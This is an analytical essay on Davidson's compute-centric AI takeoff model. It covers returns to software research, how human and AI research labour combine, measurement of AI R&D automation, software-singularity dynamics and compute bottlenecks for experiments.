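In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Dividing that growth rate by Davidson's 20% would give an r of about 13. This is far too high, because the price of using an AI differs from the compute needed to train it.

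Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, which the Full Takeoff Model counts separately as operations per dollar. Competition can also push prices down without technical progress, if companies accept lower profits. And developers can use more compute in training to get a model that costs less to run. For example, a small model trained for a very long time can match a larger one that took less compute to train, and be much cheaper to run. This lowers the price of an answer while training efficiency stays the same.

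Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove some of these effects in an earlier study, *Price of Progress*. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, they looked only at open models, to control for competition, and divided out the falling price of hardware. That left an improvement of about 3-fold a year, close to Ho's 2024 estimate for training. This figure still measures the cost of running AI, which may not fall at the same rate as training efficiency improves. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a 4-fold gain in training efficiency makes a model 2 to 4 times cheaper to run.

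### How much of the gain depends on scale?

The module multiplies physical compute by one number for software efficiency, whatever the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether this holds for real algorithms. They trained small language models, removed recent improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested made a model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. With estimates from other studies added, the total was still below 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

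They attribute this to a few improvements that save more compute the larger the training run is. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformers behind today's language models. In their experiments, the advantage of Transformers grew steadily with compute. Extrapolated to the size of training runs in 2023, it reached 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributed another 3.7-fold gain. The total gain from all improvements at that size was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

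So a laboratory could measure rising software efficiency every year simply because it was buying more chips and getting more out of an old discovery. The measured improvement also depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, appear to improve 63% a year compared with LSTMs but have a constant 2-fold advantage over ordinary Transformers.

The argument's weak point is its extrapolation from LSTM experiments below 10^17 operations to runs around 100,000 times larger or more, where a small error in the measured trend would change the totals a lot. Ho finds the argument suggestive but doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper, and points out that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain that more easily. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a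 separate review of past advances that supports part of the argument. The review found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, r has no single value. At 10^16 operations, a tiny training run by current standards, they put the total gain at perhaps 20-fold, or about 27% a year. Dividing by Besiroglu's 36% for research on natural language gives an r of about 0.75. For the largest runs, their estimate of a 2.1-fold gain a year gives an r of about 2.1, and Ho's 2024 estimate gives 2.9. These naive ratios have all the faults described above, but they use the same research figure, and most of the difference between them comes from the size of the training run. Davidson's 1.25 lies within this range. It is reasonable if the stock of chips keeps growing as it did while the data were gathered, but probably too high for research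 on a fixed stock of hardware.

Researchers, data and computing power all grew together in the historical record, so better evidence would have to come from elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill argued this in November 2025, in an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, and proposed running experiments.

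## How is research work divided between people and AI systems?

An r of 1.25 determines how much software improves for a given amount of research, whether people or AI systems do it. To forecast a takeoff, the module also needs a rule for combining their work.

Davidson builds the rule from its two ends. At the start, people do nearly all software research, so the annual research input I is proportional to L, the number of human researchers. Once AI can do every task, I is proportional to C, the effective compute that runs AI researchers. In between, AI systems do a fraction f of the research tasks, called the automated share. The simple version of the rule in *Takeoff speeds report* is

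I = L^(1 − f) × C^f

The formula reduces to L when f is 0 and to C when f is 1. It is easiest to follow if C is the number of human researchers whose work the AI systems could match. Suppose a field has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute for AI systems to match the work of another 100,000. Research input is 1,000 with no automation, about 3,200 when AI does a quarter of the tasks, and 10,000 when AI does half. It reaches 100,000 only when AI does all of them.

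The formula comes from a Cobb-Douglas production function, which treats research as a long list of small tasks whose inputs are multiplied together. If one task gets no work, the product is zero, so spreading work evenly gives a larger product. People therefore divide their time equally among the tasks that AI can't do, and AI systems divide theirs equally among the rest. The full calculation also produces a multiplier that varies with f but never exceeds 2, which Davidson drops as unimportant.

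Each task on the list is as small as possible, so that AI either does it or doesn't. Davidson weights tasks by the pay people earn while doing them, so f is a share of paid research time before automation. He chose this approach because he had found nothing more promising in an earlier review of growth models, and because economists who study advanced AI, such as Aghion, Jones and Jones, tend to use it. It can also attribute a good part of the economic growth of the last 150 years to automation.

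AI can raise research input either by taking over more tasks or by putting more AI workers on the tasks it already does. Economists call these the extensive and intensive margins of automation. *GATE* (2025), a later model from Epoch AI, uses the same distinction.

### When AI adds more than hiring does

While f stays constant, the growth rate of research input is a weighted average:

growth of I = (1 − f) × growth of L + f × growth of C

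Davidson expects human input to grow 25% a year after wake-up, and uses a round figure of 100% a year for growth in effective compute. If AI does a fraction f of the research, more AI labour adds f × 100%, which passes 25% when f reaches about 0.25. By this estimate, hiring matters more than AI until that point.

Davidson admits the calculation is rough. It compares AI's contribution with the full 25%, although the human contribution shrinks to (1 − f) × 25% as people do fewer of the tasks. Correcting this alone lowers the threshold to 0.2, but tasks that only people can do hold back the rest, which raises it. Davidson guesses the realistic figure is about 0.35. According to a note beside the guess, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch might work it out properly.

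This calculation also leaves out the gain from raising f. When AI takes over a task, many AI systems replace a few people, so research input rises even if L and C haven't grown. Suppose AI systems put 100 times as much work into each of their tasks as people put into each of theirs. In the simple version, automating another 5% of tasks then raises research input by about a quarter, as much as a year of hiring. If AI takes over another 5% of tasks each year, it could become a larger source of growth in research input than hiring well before it does a quarter of the work.

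### How unautomated tasks hold research back

The simple version is seriously flawed because it lets more AI labour raise research input without limit as soon as AI can do some of the tasks. If AI did only 10% of the tasks, a billionfold increase in AI labour would still make research input 8 times as large. But a billion AI systems that could only write test code wouldn't help much if a handful of people still had to choose every experiment.

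The simulation therefore uses a more general formula, called a CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the same kind of function governs software research, hardware research, and the production of goods and services. In its basic form,

I = [average over all tasks of (work on the task)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The substitution parameter ρ (rho) sets how much plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. At ρ = 1, the substitution is complete, and only the total amount of work matters. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the simple version. When ρ is very negative, the task with the least work on it determines the result. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, based on evidence that he considers only weakly relevant.

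Suppose AI takes over half of the research tasks. The people who did them move to the other half, where each task now gets twice as much human work as before. If AI systems only match that amount on their own tasks, every task gets twice as much work, and research input doubles. In general, automating a fraction f of the tasks raises research input by a factor of at least 1/(1 − f), because a task doesn't count as automated until AI can match people at it.

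If AI labour is unlimited, the automated tasks drop out of the average, because a huge number raised to the power −0.5 is almost zero. The average then falls by half. The formula raises it to the power 1/ρ, or −2, so halving it makes research input 4 times as large. With the doubling from moving people, the total increase is 8-fold. In general, the gain from AI labour is at most 1/(1 − f)^2, so automation can multiply research input by no more than 1/(1 − f)^3.

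Between these limits, the result depends on k, the amount of AI work on each automated task divided by the amount of human work on each remaining task:

gain in research input = 1 / [(1 − f) × (1 − f + f/√k)^2]

| Share of tasks automated | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 17 | 38 | 64 |

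Davidson rounds the first and last columns, for example giving a gain of 4 to 60 times when AI has automated 75% of tasks. The later tasks matter far more than the early ones. Automating the first 20% of tasks cannot double research input, while going from 50% to 75% raises the limit on the gain eightfold, and at 90% that limit would be 1,000 times.

These figures describe the jump in research input if AI took over the tasks overnight. Software wouldn't keep improving 8 or 64 times as fast, because faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. The parallelization penalty also reduces the immediate effect. With λ at two-thirds, 8 times as much research input yields only 4 times as much progress that year. But growth in the human workforce multiplies AI's gain, so if the workforce doubles while AI doubles its output, research input quadruples. The simulation also reserves a fixed share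 of tasks for physical compute. Neither people nor AI systems can take over those tasks, so the simulation's limits are lower than those in the table.

The choice of ρ affects how much extra AI labour contributes. With half of the tasks automated and k at 100, the simple version gives a gain of 20, compared with 6.6 at ρ = −0.5. Another hundredfold increase in AI labour raises the first figure to 200 but the second only to 7.8. So at ρ = −0.5, until all tasks are automated, extra copies of an AI soon add little, and further progress depends on automating more tasks.

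This pattern is familiar in the wider economy. As machines took over farming, its share of output fell, while the shares of education and healthcare, which are harder to automate, grew. Davidson also uses this pattern to represent new kinds of work. The model's list of tasks is fixed, so if AI makes a new human job necessary, he treats it as extra demand for an existing task that AI can't yet do.

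The same effect suggests that Davidson's threshold of 0.35 depends heavily on k. With ρ at −0.5 and human input growing 25% a year, 100% growth in AI labour contributes more than hiring at f = 0.35 only if k is about 5. If k is 100, the threshold rises to 0.71. But automating more tasks still brings large gains. With k near 100, going from 35% to 40% of tasks raises research input by 22%, while a year's growth in AI labour on the tasks already automated adds only 4%. Together, these gains roughly equal those from a year of hiring. In Davidson's central scenario, AI goes from performing 20% of the economy's tasks to 100% in about 5 years, or 16 percentage points a year. If research tasks are automated at a roughly similar rate, AI contributes more than hiring from the start of takeoff.

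There is little direct evidence on the value of ρ in AI research. Economists have estimated it for other industries, usually for labour and machinery, but those estimates may not apply here. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson later argued that mental work can probably replace computing power more easily in AI research than those estimates suggest. His argument is about experiments, and doesn't establish how well plentiful AI work on one research task makes up for scarce human work on another. A ρ closer to 0 would make partial automation more powerful. At −0.25, for example, the limit for 50% automation would be 32 instead of 8.

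### What it takes to automate a task

In the simulation, AI takes over a task only when a large enough training run has produced an AI that can do it and there is enough compute to run AI systems in place of all the people doing the task.

The date when AI takes over a research task nearly always depends on the size of the training run. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson interpolates between the training runs needed for 20% and for 100% of tasks, and in the full-length report he calls his way of filling in the curve "pretty hacky". If those two training runs were 4 orders of magnitude apart and tasks were spread evenly between them, each tenfold increase in effective compute would automate another 20% of all tasks, and each doubling of software efficiency another 6%. The actual spread of tasks is one of the least certain parts of the model, and it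 determines how suddenly research passes from people to AI.

According to Open Philanthropy's older copy of the summary, one working AI system is enough to show that AI can perform a task, but automating the task requires running enough systems to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI systems have to write more than a billion equally good ones before it makes sense for the people to move to other work. Automating one task can also increase the number of AI systems needed to automate another, for example if people who used to write emails become programmers.

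Davidson assumes the hardest tasks need an AI that performs 10^17 effective operations a second, and the easiest 20% need 10^15 or less. The spread is only a factor of 100, compared with 10,000 for training. One reason is that a model that takes 10 times as much compute to run typically takes about 100 times as much to train. Another is that some tasks take a long time to show whether the AI has done well, which increases the compute needed to train the AI but not to run it.

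Compute for running AI systems delays the automation of research only if capable AI turns out to need very little training, because the world would then have few chips when capable AI arrived. Suppose instead that a laboratory spends four months on a training run of 10^32 effective operations, then uses a tenth of the same computing power to run AI researchers. If each needs 10^15 operations a second, the laboratory could run about a billion of them. By comparison, the simulation starts with 1.6 million people in the whole field of AI software research in 2022.

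Davidson assumes that AI will do a task more cheaply than people almost as soon as it can do it at all, so the model has no separate condition for cost. He estimated that renting enough chips to match a human brain, at a typical estimate of 10^15 operations a second, already cost about $10 an hour, and he expected that price to fall. The assumption could be wrong for a while if demand drives up the price of chips, or if the first AI that can do a task is unusually expensive to run.

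With so much compute available for running AI, developers might not need such large training runs. They can let an AI think for longer, or have it write many answers and pick the best. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to each maths problem and choosing among them helped as much as using a model 30 times larger. Davidson thinks this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude. When he adds this effect to the simulation, full automation arrives about 5 years earlier in the central scenario. The effect also weakens the link between training compute and f, because a laboratory could automate a task either by training a better model or by using more compute to run the one it has.

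Research tasks need slightly smaller training runs than tasks in the wider economy, so AI has already sped up its own development by the time takeoff begins. This head start shortens takeoff in the economy but not in research. In the simulated runs, AI takes a median of 4.3 years to go from 20% to 100% of research tasks, compared with 2.9 years for tasks in the economy.

Once AI can do a research task and there is enough compute to run it, the simulation assigns the task to AI immediately, although a real laboratory would need time to change how it works. Davidson expects shorter delays in AI research than elsewhere, since laboratories don't have to win over customers and face fewer regulations. People also don't need to change careers if AI takes over only parts of their jobs. Davidson cites a 2018 study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, which found that machine learning could do some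 of the tasks in most occupations but all of them in very few.

### How much AI labour is there?

Three more assumptions set the size of C relative to L. All three are crude, and two look badly wrong or inconsistent, but they matter less than one might expect.

Davidson assumes that an AI researcher has a one-off productivity advantage of 60 over a person of equal ability. He gets this figure by multiplying three guesses. AI systems don't sleep or take time off, while people work about 8 hours in 24, which gives a factor of 3. He allows a factor of 2 for better motivation and 10 for speed. Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, whose help Davidson acknowledges, think that AI could work 1,000 times faster than people. With λ at two-thirds, Davidson counts this as a tenfold gain over 1,000 people working side by side.

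Davidson considered raising the advantage to 6,000, because every copy could be as good as the best AI researcher and the most productive people earn over 100 times the world's average income. He left this out because human researchers are already close to the top of that range of productivity. The factor of 10 for speed makes sense only with a parallelization penalty. If λ were 1, there would be no penalty, so working faster would be no better than having more workers, and the advantage would be 6.

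The second assumption is the share of the world's computing power that runs AI software researchers. This share rises quickly after wake-up, to about 10% in the full-length report and about 20% in the summary. Davidson justifies this high share by the demand for better software at that point. Using a tenth of all chips to improve AI would be a large commitment, since the same chips could be used to make money elsewhere.

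Davidson estimated that 1.6 million people worked on AI software in 2022. He multiplied the world's population by the share of world output spent on software research, about 0.02%. He says the true number is 10 to 100 times lower, because this method assumes that AI researchers earn an average income and use an average amount of equipment, when in fact they earn far more and their equipment is unusually expensive. His other estimate, 20,000 good researchers, falls within that corrected range.

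Counting too many people makes it look harder to replace them all, but AI systems exceed what is needed by so much that the automation dates hardly change. The error also makes k too low, which has little effect when ρ is −0.5. Suppose that AI does half of the tasks and k appears to be 100. If there are really 100 times fewer people, k is 10,000, and research input grows by a factor of 7.8 instead of 6.6. Doubling the share of chips from 10% to 20% raises that factor only from 6.6 to 7.0.

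These errors would matter much more in the simple version, where a hundredfold change in AI labour per person changes the gain tenfold if AI does half of the tasks. The errors also matter at full automation, when no human tasks are left to limit what extra AI labour can add.

### How much AI research has AI already automated?

Much of the model depends on f, but nobody has measured its present value. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence in March 2026 in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* and found large gaps. They report that AI was generating 50% of new code at Google, and that 47% of software developers in a 2025 survey used AI tools daily. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI.

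In the model, f is a share of the paid time that research used to take. Code is only one product of research, so the share of code at Google doesn't show that f is about 0.5 there. An f of 0.5 would multiply research input by 2 to 8 in the model.

Writing code takes up only part of researchers' paid time. They also think of ideas, decide which are worth testing, design experiments, monitor training runs and interpret the results. Suppose writing code took 30% of that time before AI, and AI now does half of the coding. Then f would be 0.15, and the gain in research input would be between 1.2 and 1.6.

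Even 0.15 could be too high. When AI writes a function, a person may still have to describe, check and fix it, and those all count as tasks that people do. AI also makes code so easy to produce that developers may generate a lot of code they would never have written themselves. Calculators, an extreme case, do nearly all of a researcher's arithmetic, yet Davidson counts such tools as a very small share of research tasks because laboratories spend so little on them compared with salaries.

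The share of code could also underestimate f, because AI helps with other parts of research. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that already produce charts and look for patterns across experiments. They also cite a study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. If AI took over choosing what to test, f might rise a lot without any change in the share of code.

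Benchmarks don't settle the question either. Most test software engineering, and few test whether an AI can come up with good research ideas or choose between them. A high score also doesn't show how much faster a laboratory works, because benchmarks leave out the effort of fitting AI into a real project. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that companies track several quantities within their own research teams.

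How researchers spend their time is the closest measure of f. If AI now does tasks that used to take 20% of their paid hours, and researchers no longer spend any time on them, f is at least 0.2. To make the comparison, a laboratory would need records from before it adopted AI. It would also have to count new work, such as checking the AI systems' work, which offsets some of the time saved.

Another proposed measure is the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than to people. In the simple version of the model, the share spent on running AI researchers would equal f if companies paid for each input according to what it adds. With ρ at −0.5, that share could be far lower. For example, it would be only about 9% if AI did half of the tasks and k were 100. AI could therefore do much of the research even if companies spent little on AI researchers. High capital spending wouldn't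 show that AI does much of the research either, because AI companies also buy enormous amounts of computing power for experiments. Separating the computing power used for AI researchers from that used for experiments would require figures on how companies use their chips, which Chan and colleagues also want companies to track.

Staff surveys and controlled trials could measure how much AI increases a team's output, which in the model puts limits on f, the automated share. If AI has made research input 1.5 times as large, f must be between 13% and 33%. The lower figure assumes unlimited AI labour, and the upper one assumes that AI systems only just match people on each task. A company that also knew how much AI labour it was using per task could narrow that range. Staff may misjudge how much AI helps them, so trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI would be more reliable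 than surveys. But trials take much more effort and would be hard to run on projects that last for months.

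## When does AI-run research make software improve ever faster?

Suppose AI has taken over the last research task, so human labor is no longer a bottleneck. Suppose also that the number of chips is fixed and that AI researchers need only chips to run. Research input is then proportional to software efficiency, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling takes more research than the one before, so progress speeds up only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the amount of research each doubling requires.

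With r at 1.25, each doubling takes 1.74 times as much research as the last. A workforce twice the size finishes it in 1.74/2, or 0.87, of the time, so each doubling arrives sooner than the one before. With r at 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research, and the doubled workforce needs 1.19 times as long. In general,

length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

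This ratio is below 1 when r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals. In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calls the accelerating case a "software singularity" and the slowing case a "software fizzle". Epoch AI uses Ajeya Cotra's names for them, "foom" and "fizzle".

### How long each path lasts

The same threshold comes out of the law of research. Cumulative research R grows each year by the annual input. That input is proportional to software efficiency, which is proportional to R^r. So, for some constant k,

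dR/dt = k × R^r

If r is below 1, research and efficiency keep growing, but at a falling percentage rate. If r is above 1, dividing both sides by R^r and adding up over time gives

1/R^(r − 1) = 1/R₀^(r − 1) − (r − 1) × k × t

where R₀ is the cumulative research at the start. The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a definite date. For the left-hand side to be zero, R must be infinite, and so must software efficiency. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

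For r = 1.25, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only 7.7 times as long as the first (1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + …). The table gives all times as multiples of the time the first doubling takes.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about a million-fold) | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
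| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 | 164 | no end |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | no end |
| 1.05 | 0.97 | 8.7 | 15 | 31 |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| 2.5 | 0.66 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The ratio never falls to a half, however high r is, because the workforce only doubles and the work never shrinks. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes an example of this limiting case that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Solomonoff assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, so AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then one year, then six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years.

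These equations could describe much of the growth in software efficiency well but fail as software approaches its limits, so using them doesn't require believing that efficiency can become infinite.

Ord also objects that improvements arrive in steps. AI researchers have to find an improvement and put it to use before it can help them find the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and proves that efficiency can reach infinity by a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, which he thinks is very unlikely. If the generation time has a minimum, growth can still accelerate for a while, but it eventually becomes a fast exponential if each round improves software by a fixed percentage.

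The longer the minimum time for each trip round the loop, the sooner it limits acceleration. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month, r is 1.25, and each trip doubles efficiency. If a trip must take at least a week, the minimum starts to matter after about 11 doublings, when software is about 2,000 times as efficient as at the start. If a trip must take at least a month, progress never accelerates, though software still becomes about 4,000 times as efficient in a year.

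### What the parallelization penalty changes

With a parallelization penalty, twice as many researchers add only 2^λ times as much to the research total each year. Software then accelerates only if r × λ is above 1. (The r that Erdil and colleagues use already includes the penalty, so their threshold is still 1.)

Davidson argues in *Takeoff speeds report* that the penalty makes little difference to whether a singularity happens, because the historical data fix only the product r × λ. That is true of the threshold, but the penalty does slow the acceleration. With λ at two-thirds and r at 1.875, the product is still 1.25, but each doubling takes 0.91 times as long as the last instead of 0.87. Software then takes about 11 times as long as the first doubling to reach infinity, compared with 7.7 times without the penalty.

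A bigger difficulty is that the loop depends on how much compute AI systems need to *run*, while the module's software efficiency measures how much compute developers need to *train* them. At the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range for the saving in running compute, doubling training efficiency gives a laboratory only 1.41 times as many AI researchers, and r would have to be above 2 for software to accelerate. But the laboratory could use the gain to train more capable AI instead. If that helps research as much as doubling the number of researchers twice, as Davidson and Houlden also estimated, an r above 0.5 would be enough. So even if we knew r precisely for training efficiency, we wouldn't know whether software would accelerate.

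### How long would the first doubling take?

*Takeoff speeds report* makes a rough estimate, starting from the 4 million researcher-years that Davidson expects a software doubling to take by the time AI can do every cognitive task. A laboratory that trained such an AI in four months, with 10^32 effective operations, could run about 100 million AI researchers on a tenth of its computing power, if each needed 10^16 operations a second.

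Dividing 4 million researcher-years by 100 million researchers gives 0.04 years, or about two weeks. Davidson writes that the doubling would take about a month and doesn't explain the difference. The division leaves out the workforce's growth during the doubling, which shortens the time to about 10 days if r is 1.25.

The same work would take 2 million people two years. The AI workforce is 50 times as large, so it takes two weeks.

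Davidson's summary also gives a simpler argument. Software was already doubling roughly once a year, and AI able to do every task would increase the labour in software research more than tenfold. On this basis he expects the first doubling to take a month or less.

He calls the inputs to the longer calculation conservative, but less conservative ones give answers that are hard to believe. In the simulation, AI researchers have a one-off 60-fold productivity advantage, which would cut the doubling time from two weeks to about six hours. If the AI had needed 10^36 operations to train, as in Davidson's central scenario, and still 10^16 a second to run, the laboratory could run a trillion AI researchers. The calculation then gives a doubling time of two minutes, with each AI researcher contributing two minutes' work. Research can't be divided up like that, because some of it depends on earlier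 results.

The model allows for this with the parallelization penalty. With λ at two-thirds throughout, including the years of human research, the original 100 million AI researchers would take about eight weeks instead of two, because the penalty is much heavier for 100 million researchers working at once than for the human field. A month is therefore a reasonable round figure, though the inputs are guesses and the estimate assumes that experiments don't slow the work down.

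### Fizzling can still be fast

If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the early ones are fast enough that software efficiency still rises more than 100-fold in the first year. In Davidson's simulations, software was almost always doubling in under six months by the time AI could do everything, with or without a singularity.

Software progress fizzles out only if the stock of chips also stays fixed. If the computing power used to run AI researchers grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows at r/(1 − r) times that rate. For r = 0.8 the multiple is 4, so 30% annual growth in computing power would sustain 120% growth in software efficiency. The multiple increases as r approaches 1 from below. Epoch AI makes the related point that hardware and software can accelerate together under considerably weaker conditions than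 software needs to accelerate alone.

### What a singularity would mean for takeoff time

If research is no easier to automate than other work, the fully automated loop begins only as takeoff ends, and can't shorten it.

If research is easier to automate, the loop can help AI cross the last part of the gap. Suppose that AI takes over all software research when full automation of the economy still requires ten times more effective compute, and that software has to supply the whole increase. If the first doubling takes one month, the tenfold increase takes 2.9 months when r is 1.25, which leads to a singularity, and 4.1 months when r is 0.8, which leads to a fizzle. The difference is about five weeks, in a takeoff that lasts years.

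The r = 1 threshold applies only once AI does all the research. If AI permanently did a fraction f of the tasks, then under the simple version of the rule for combining human and AI work, software would accelerate on fixed chips only if r × f were above 1. With r at 1.25, AI would have to do more than 80% of the research. In the version with ρ at −0.5, no fixed share below 100% is enough, because the remaining human tasks limit what extra AI researchers can add. Progress can still speed up before full automation, but only as AI takes over more tasks or other inputs grow.

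In the simulated runs, most of the speed-up comes from this transition. These are the median times for software efficiency to double, as Davidson reports them:

| Years before full automation | Software doubling time |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years |

The doubling time falls to a sixth of its length in one year, before AI can do all the work in the economy. On fixed hardware with r at 1.25, the fully automated loop would take about 13 doublings to shorten it that much.

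A short takeoff doesn't require a singularity. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the framework, calculates a takeoff of about 3 years by dividing a gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude by a constant speed of 1.3 orders of magnitude a year. Software contributes 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, twice its rate over the previous decade.

A singularity also would not make progress sudden by every definition. Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff by comparing successive doublings of world output. For example, output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. Davidson calls takeoff fast on this measure if each doubling is at least four times as quick as the last, and slow if it is at most twice as quick. If we applied the measure to software instead of world output, every singularity in the table would be slow. At r = 1.25, each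 doubling is only 1.15 times as quick as the last.

A singularity would matter most after takeoff, when it could improve AI by several orders of magnitude within months, without waiting for better chips. Even without one, Davidson expects AI to go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year, unless people deliberately slow down.

A singularity would also widen the lead of the first laboratory to reach it. Suppose two laboratories have equal computing power and don't copy each other, and each takes one month to double its software's efficiency for the first time, but one starts two months after the other. If r is 1.25, the leader's software is 4.5 times as efficient as the second laboratory's when the second laboratory starts, and 16 times as efficient three months later. If r were 1, the leader's software would stay 4 times as efficient.

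The analysis so far describes growth in the amount of AI labour. Ord points out that a model of efficiency describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers grows but their ability stays the same. Real AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, so he regards such models as something of a lower bound.

### How much depends on being above 1?

When r is near the threshold of 1, a singularity and a fizzle look fairly similar for a long time, even though software improvement goes to infinity in the first and slows down forever in the second. With r at 1.05, ten doublings, or about a 1,000-fold improvement, take 8.7 times as long as the first doubling. With r at 0.95, they take about 12 times as long. The difference between r at 1.05 and r at 2.5 is much larger, though both are above the threshold.

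Davidson's best guess of 1.25 is close to the threshold of 1, and his range of 0.8 to 5 includes values on both sides of it. The simulation draws half of its values from between 0.8 and 1.25 and half from between 1.25 and 5, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range. On that scale, 1 is midway between 0.8 and 1.25, so about three-quarters of the draws are above the threshold. This estimate ignores the parallelization penalty, which the simulation varies separately.

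Davidson concludes that a software singularity is more likely than not once AI can do all the research. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also argues from the empirical evidence that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Epoch AI is more cautious, partly because its best data, from computer chess, put r slightly below 1. I think "more likely than not" is defensible for this section's idealised case, but the measurements are too uncertain to support a much stronger claim.

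Better measurements may not settle the question, because the outcome depends on r when AI takes over research, and Davidson expects r to fall as software improves. Ord adds that measured returns over any limited period can't show whether growth will continue to a singularity unless we already know the form of the equation. For example, a quantity that grew 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on would still be finite at every date, though its growth would look explosive.

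## Does a shortage of computing power for experiments hold software research back?

AI researchers need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. Testing a new training method, for example, requires training a model with it. The condition that r must be above 1 leaves out this second need, because it assumes that more AI researchers always means proportionally more research. The module allows for it through the fixed share of research tasks that only physical compute can do.

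In his summary, Davidson explains this share by analogy: computing power for experiments does a fixed fraction of the tasks in software research, as machines and equipment do in the economy and in hardware research. *Takeoff speeds report* counts only physical compute towards the reserved tasks in software research, with no credit for better algorithms. A laboratory that makes its software ten times as efficient can therefore run ten times as many AI researchers, but no more experiments.

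The published version of the simulation includes this bottleneck, although a footnote in Davidson's full-length report states that the simulation omits bottlenecks from computational experiments. Four pages later, the same report states that physical compute performs a constant fraction of tasks, as does the summary that Open Philanthropy published in June 2023. The footnote is probably left over from an earlier version of the simulation, since the full-length report is a working draft that still contains reminders to fill in missing links.

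The size of the share is harder to estimate. For hardware research Davidson uses 30%, based on figures for research in general in which labour receives 65% to 90% of the money. For the economy he uses 50%. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with no extra equipment could raise world output about 6-fold and speed up hardware research about 100-fold. He gives no such figure for software in his summary. The code, published as Epoch's *Full Takeoff Model*, takes its parameter values from a spreadsheet that users can copy and edit. The most important question is how large the share must be to change the outcome.

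### How the share moves the threshold

Take the simple version of the model first, in which inputs are multiplied together (ρ = 0). Write a for the share, E for the computing power available for experiments and W for the work of AI researchers. Research input is then

I = E^a × W^(1 − a)

On a fixed stock of chips, E stays the same while W doubles with every doubling of software efficiency. Research input therefore grows only (1 − a) times as fast as efficiency, and software accelerates only if

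r × (1 − a) > 1

Davidson uses this condition for hardware, where an r of about 5 and a share of 30% give a product of 3.5, well above 1. The margin is much smaller for software. With an r of 1.25, a share of 20% brings the product down to exactly 1, and with any larger share the singularity fizzles out. With an r of 2.5, the share could be as high as 60%. In the simulated runs, about three-quarters of the values of r are above 1, but only half are above the 1.25 that would be needed with a 20% share.

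Two other estimates of the share are higher than 20%. Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 0.75 when computing power for experiments stops growing, which corresponds to a share of 25% and would put the module's r at 0.94. Spending suggests a larger share. If companies pay for each input according to what it adds, a equals the fraction of research spending that goes to experiments. The Information reported that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. That makes a about 59%, and r would have to be above 2.4. However, the salary figure isn't limited to researchers, and one company's spending in one year is weak evidence for a constant.

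The share also affects the estimate of r. Davidson attributes all the gains to human research, but computing power for experiments was growing too. Suppose a is 20%, human research grew 20% a year and computing power for experiments grew 60%. Total research input then grew 28% a year (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60%), so an estimate of 1.25 should have been about 0.9. Multiplying by 0.8 for the fixed chips lowers it to 0.7. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also expect r to be lower than the historical estimates if computing power stops growing.

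### A ceiling on research

The simulation is stricter than the simple version, because it treats abundant thinking as a poor replacement for scarce experiments. With ρ below 0, and with E and W measured relative to their starting amounts, the formula becomes

I = [a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × W^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As W grows, its term shrinks towards zero, and research input approaches a ceiling of a^(1/ρ) × E. The table gives this ceiling for a fixed stock of chips, as a multiple of the starting research input.

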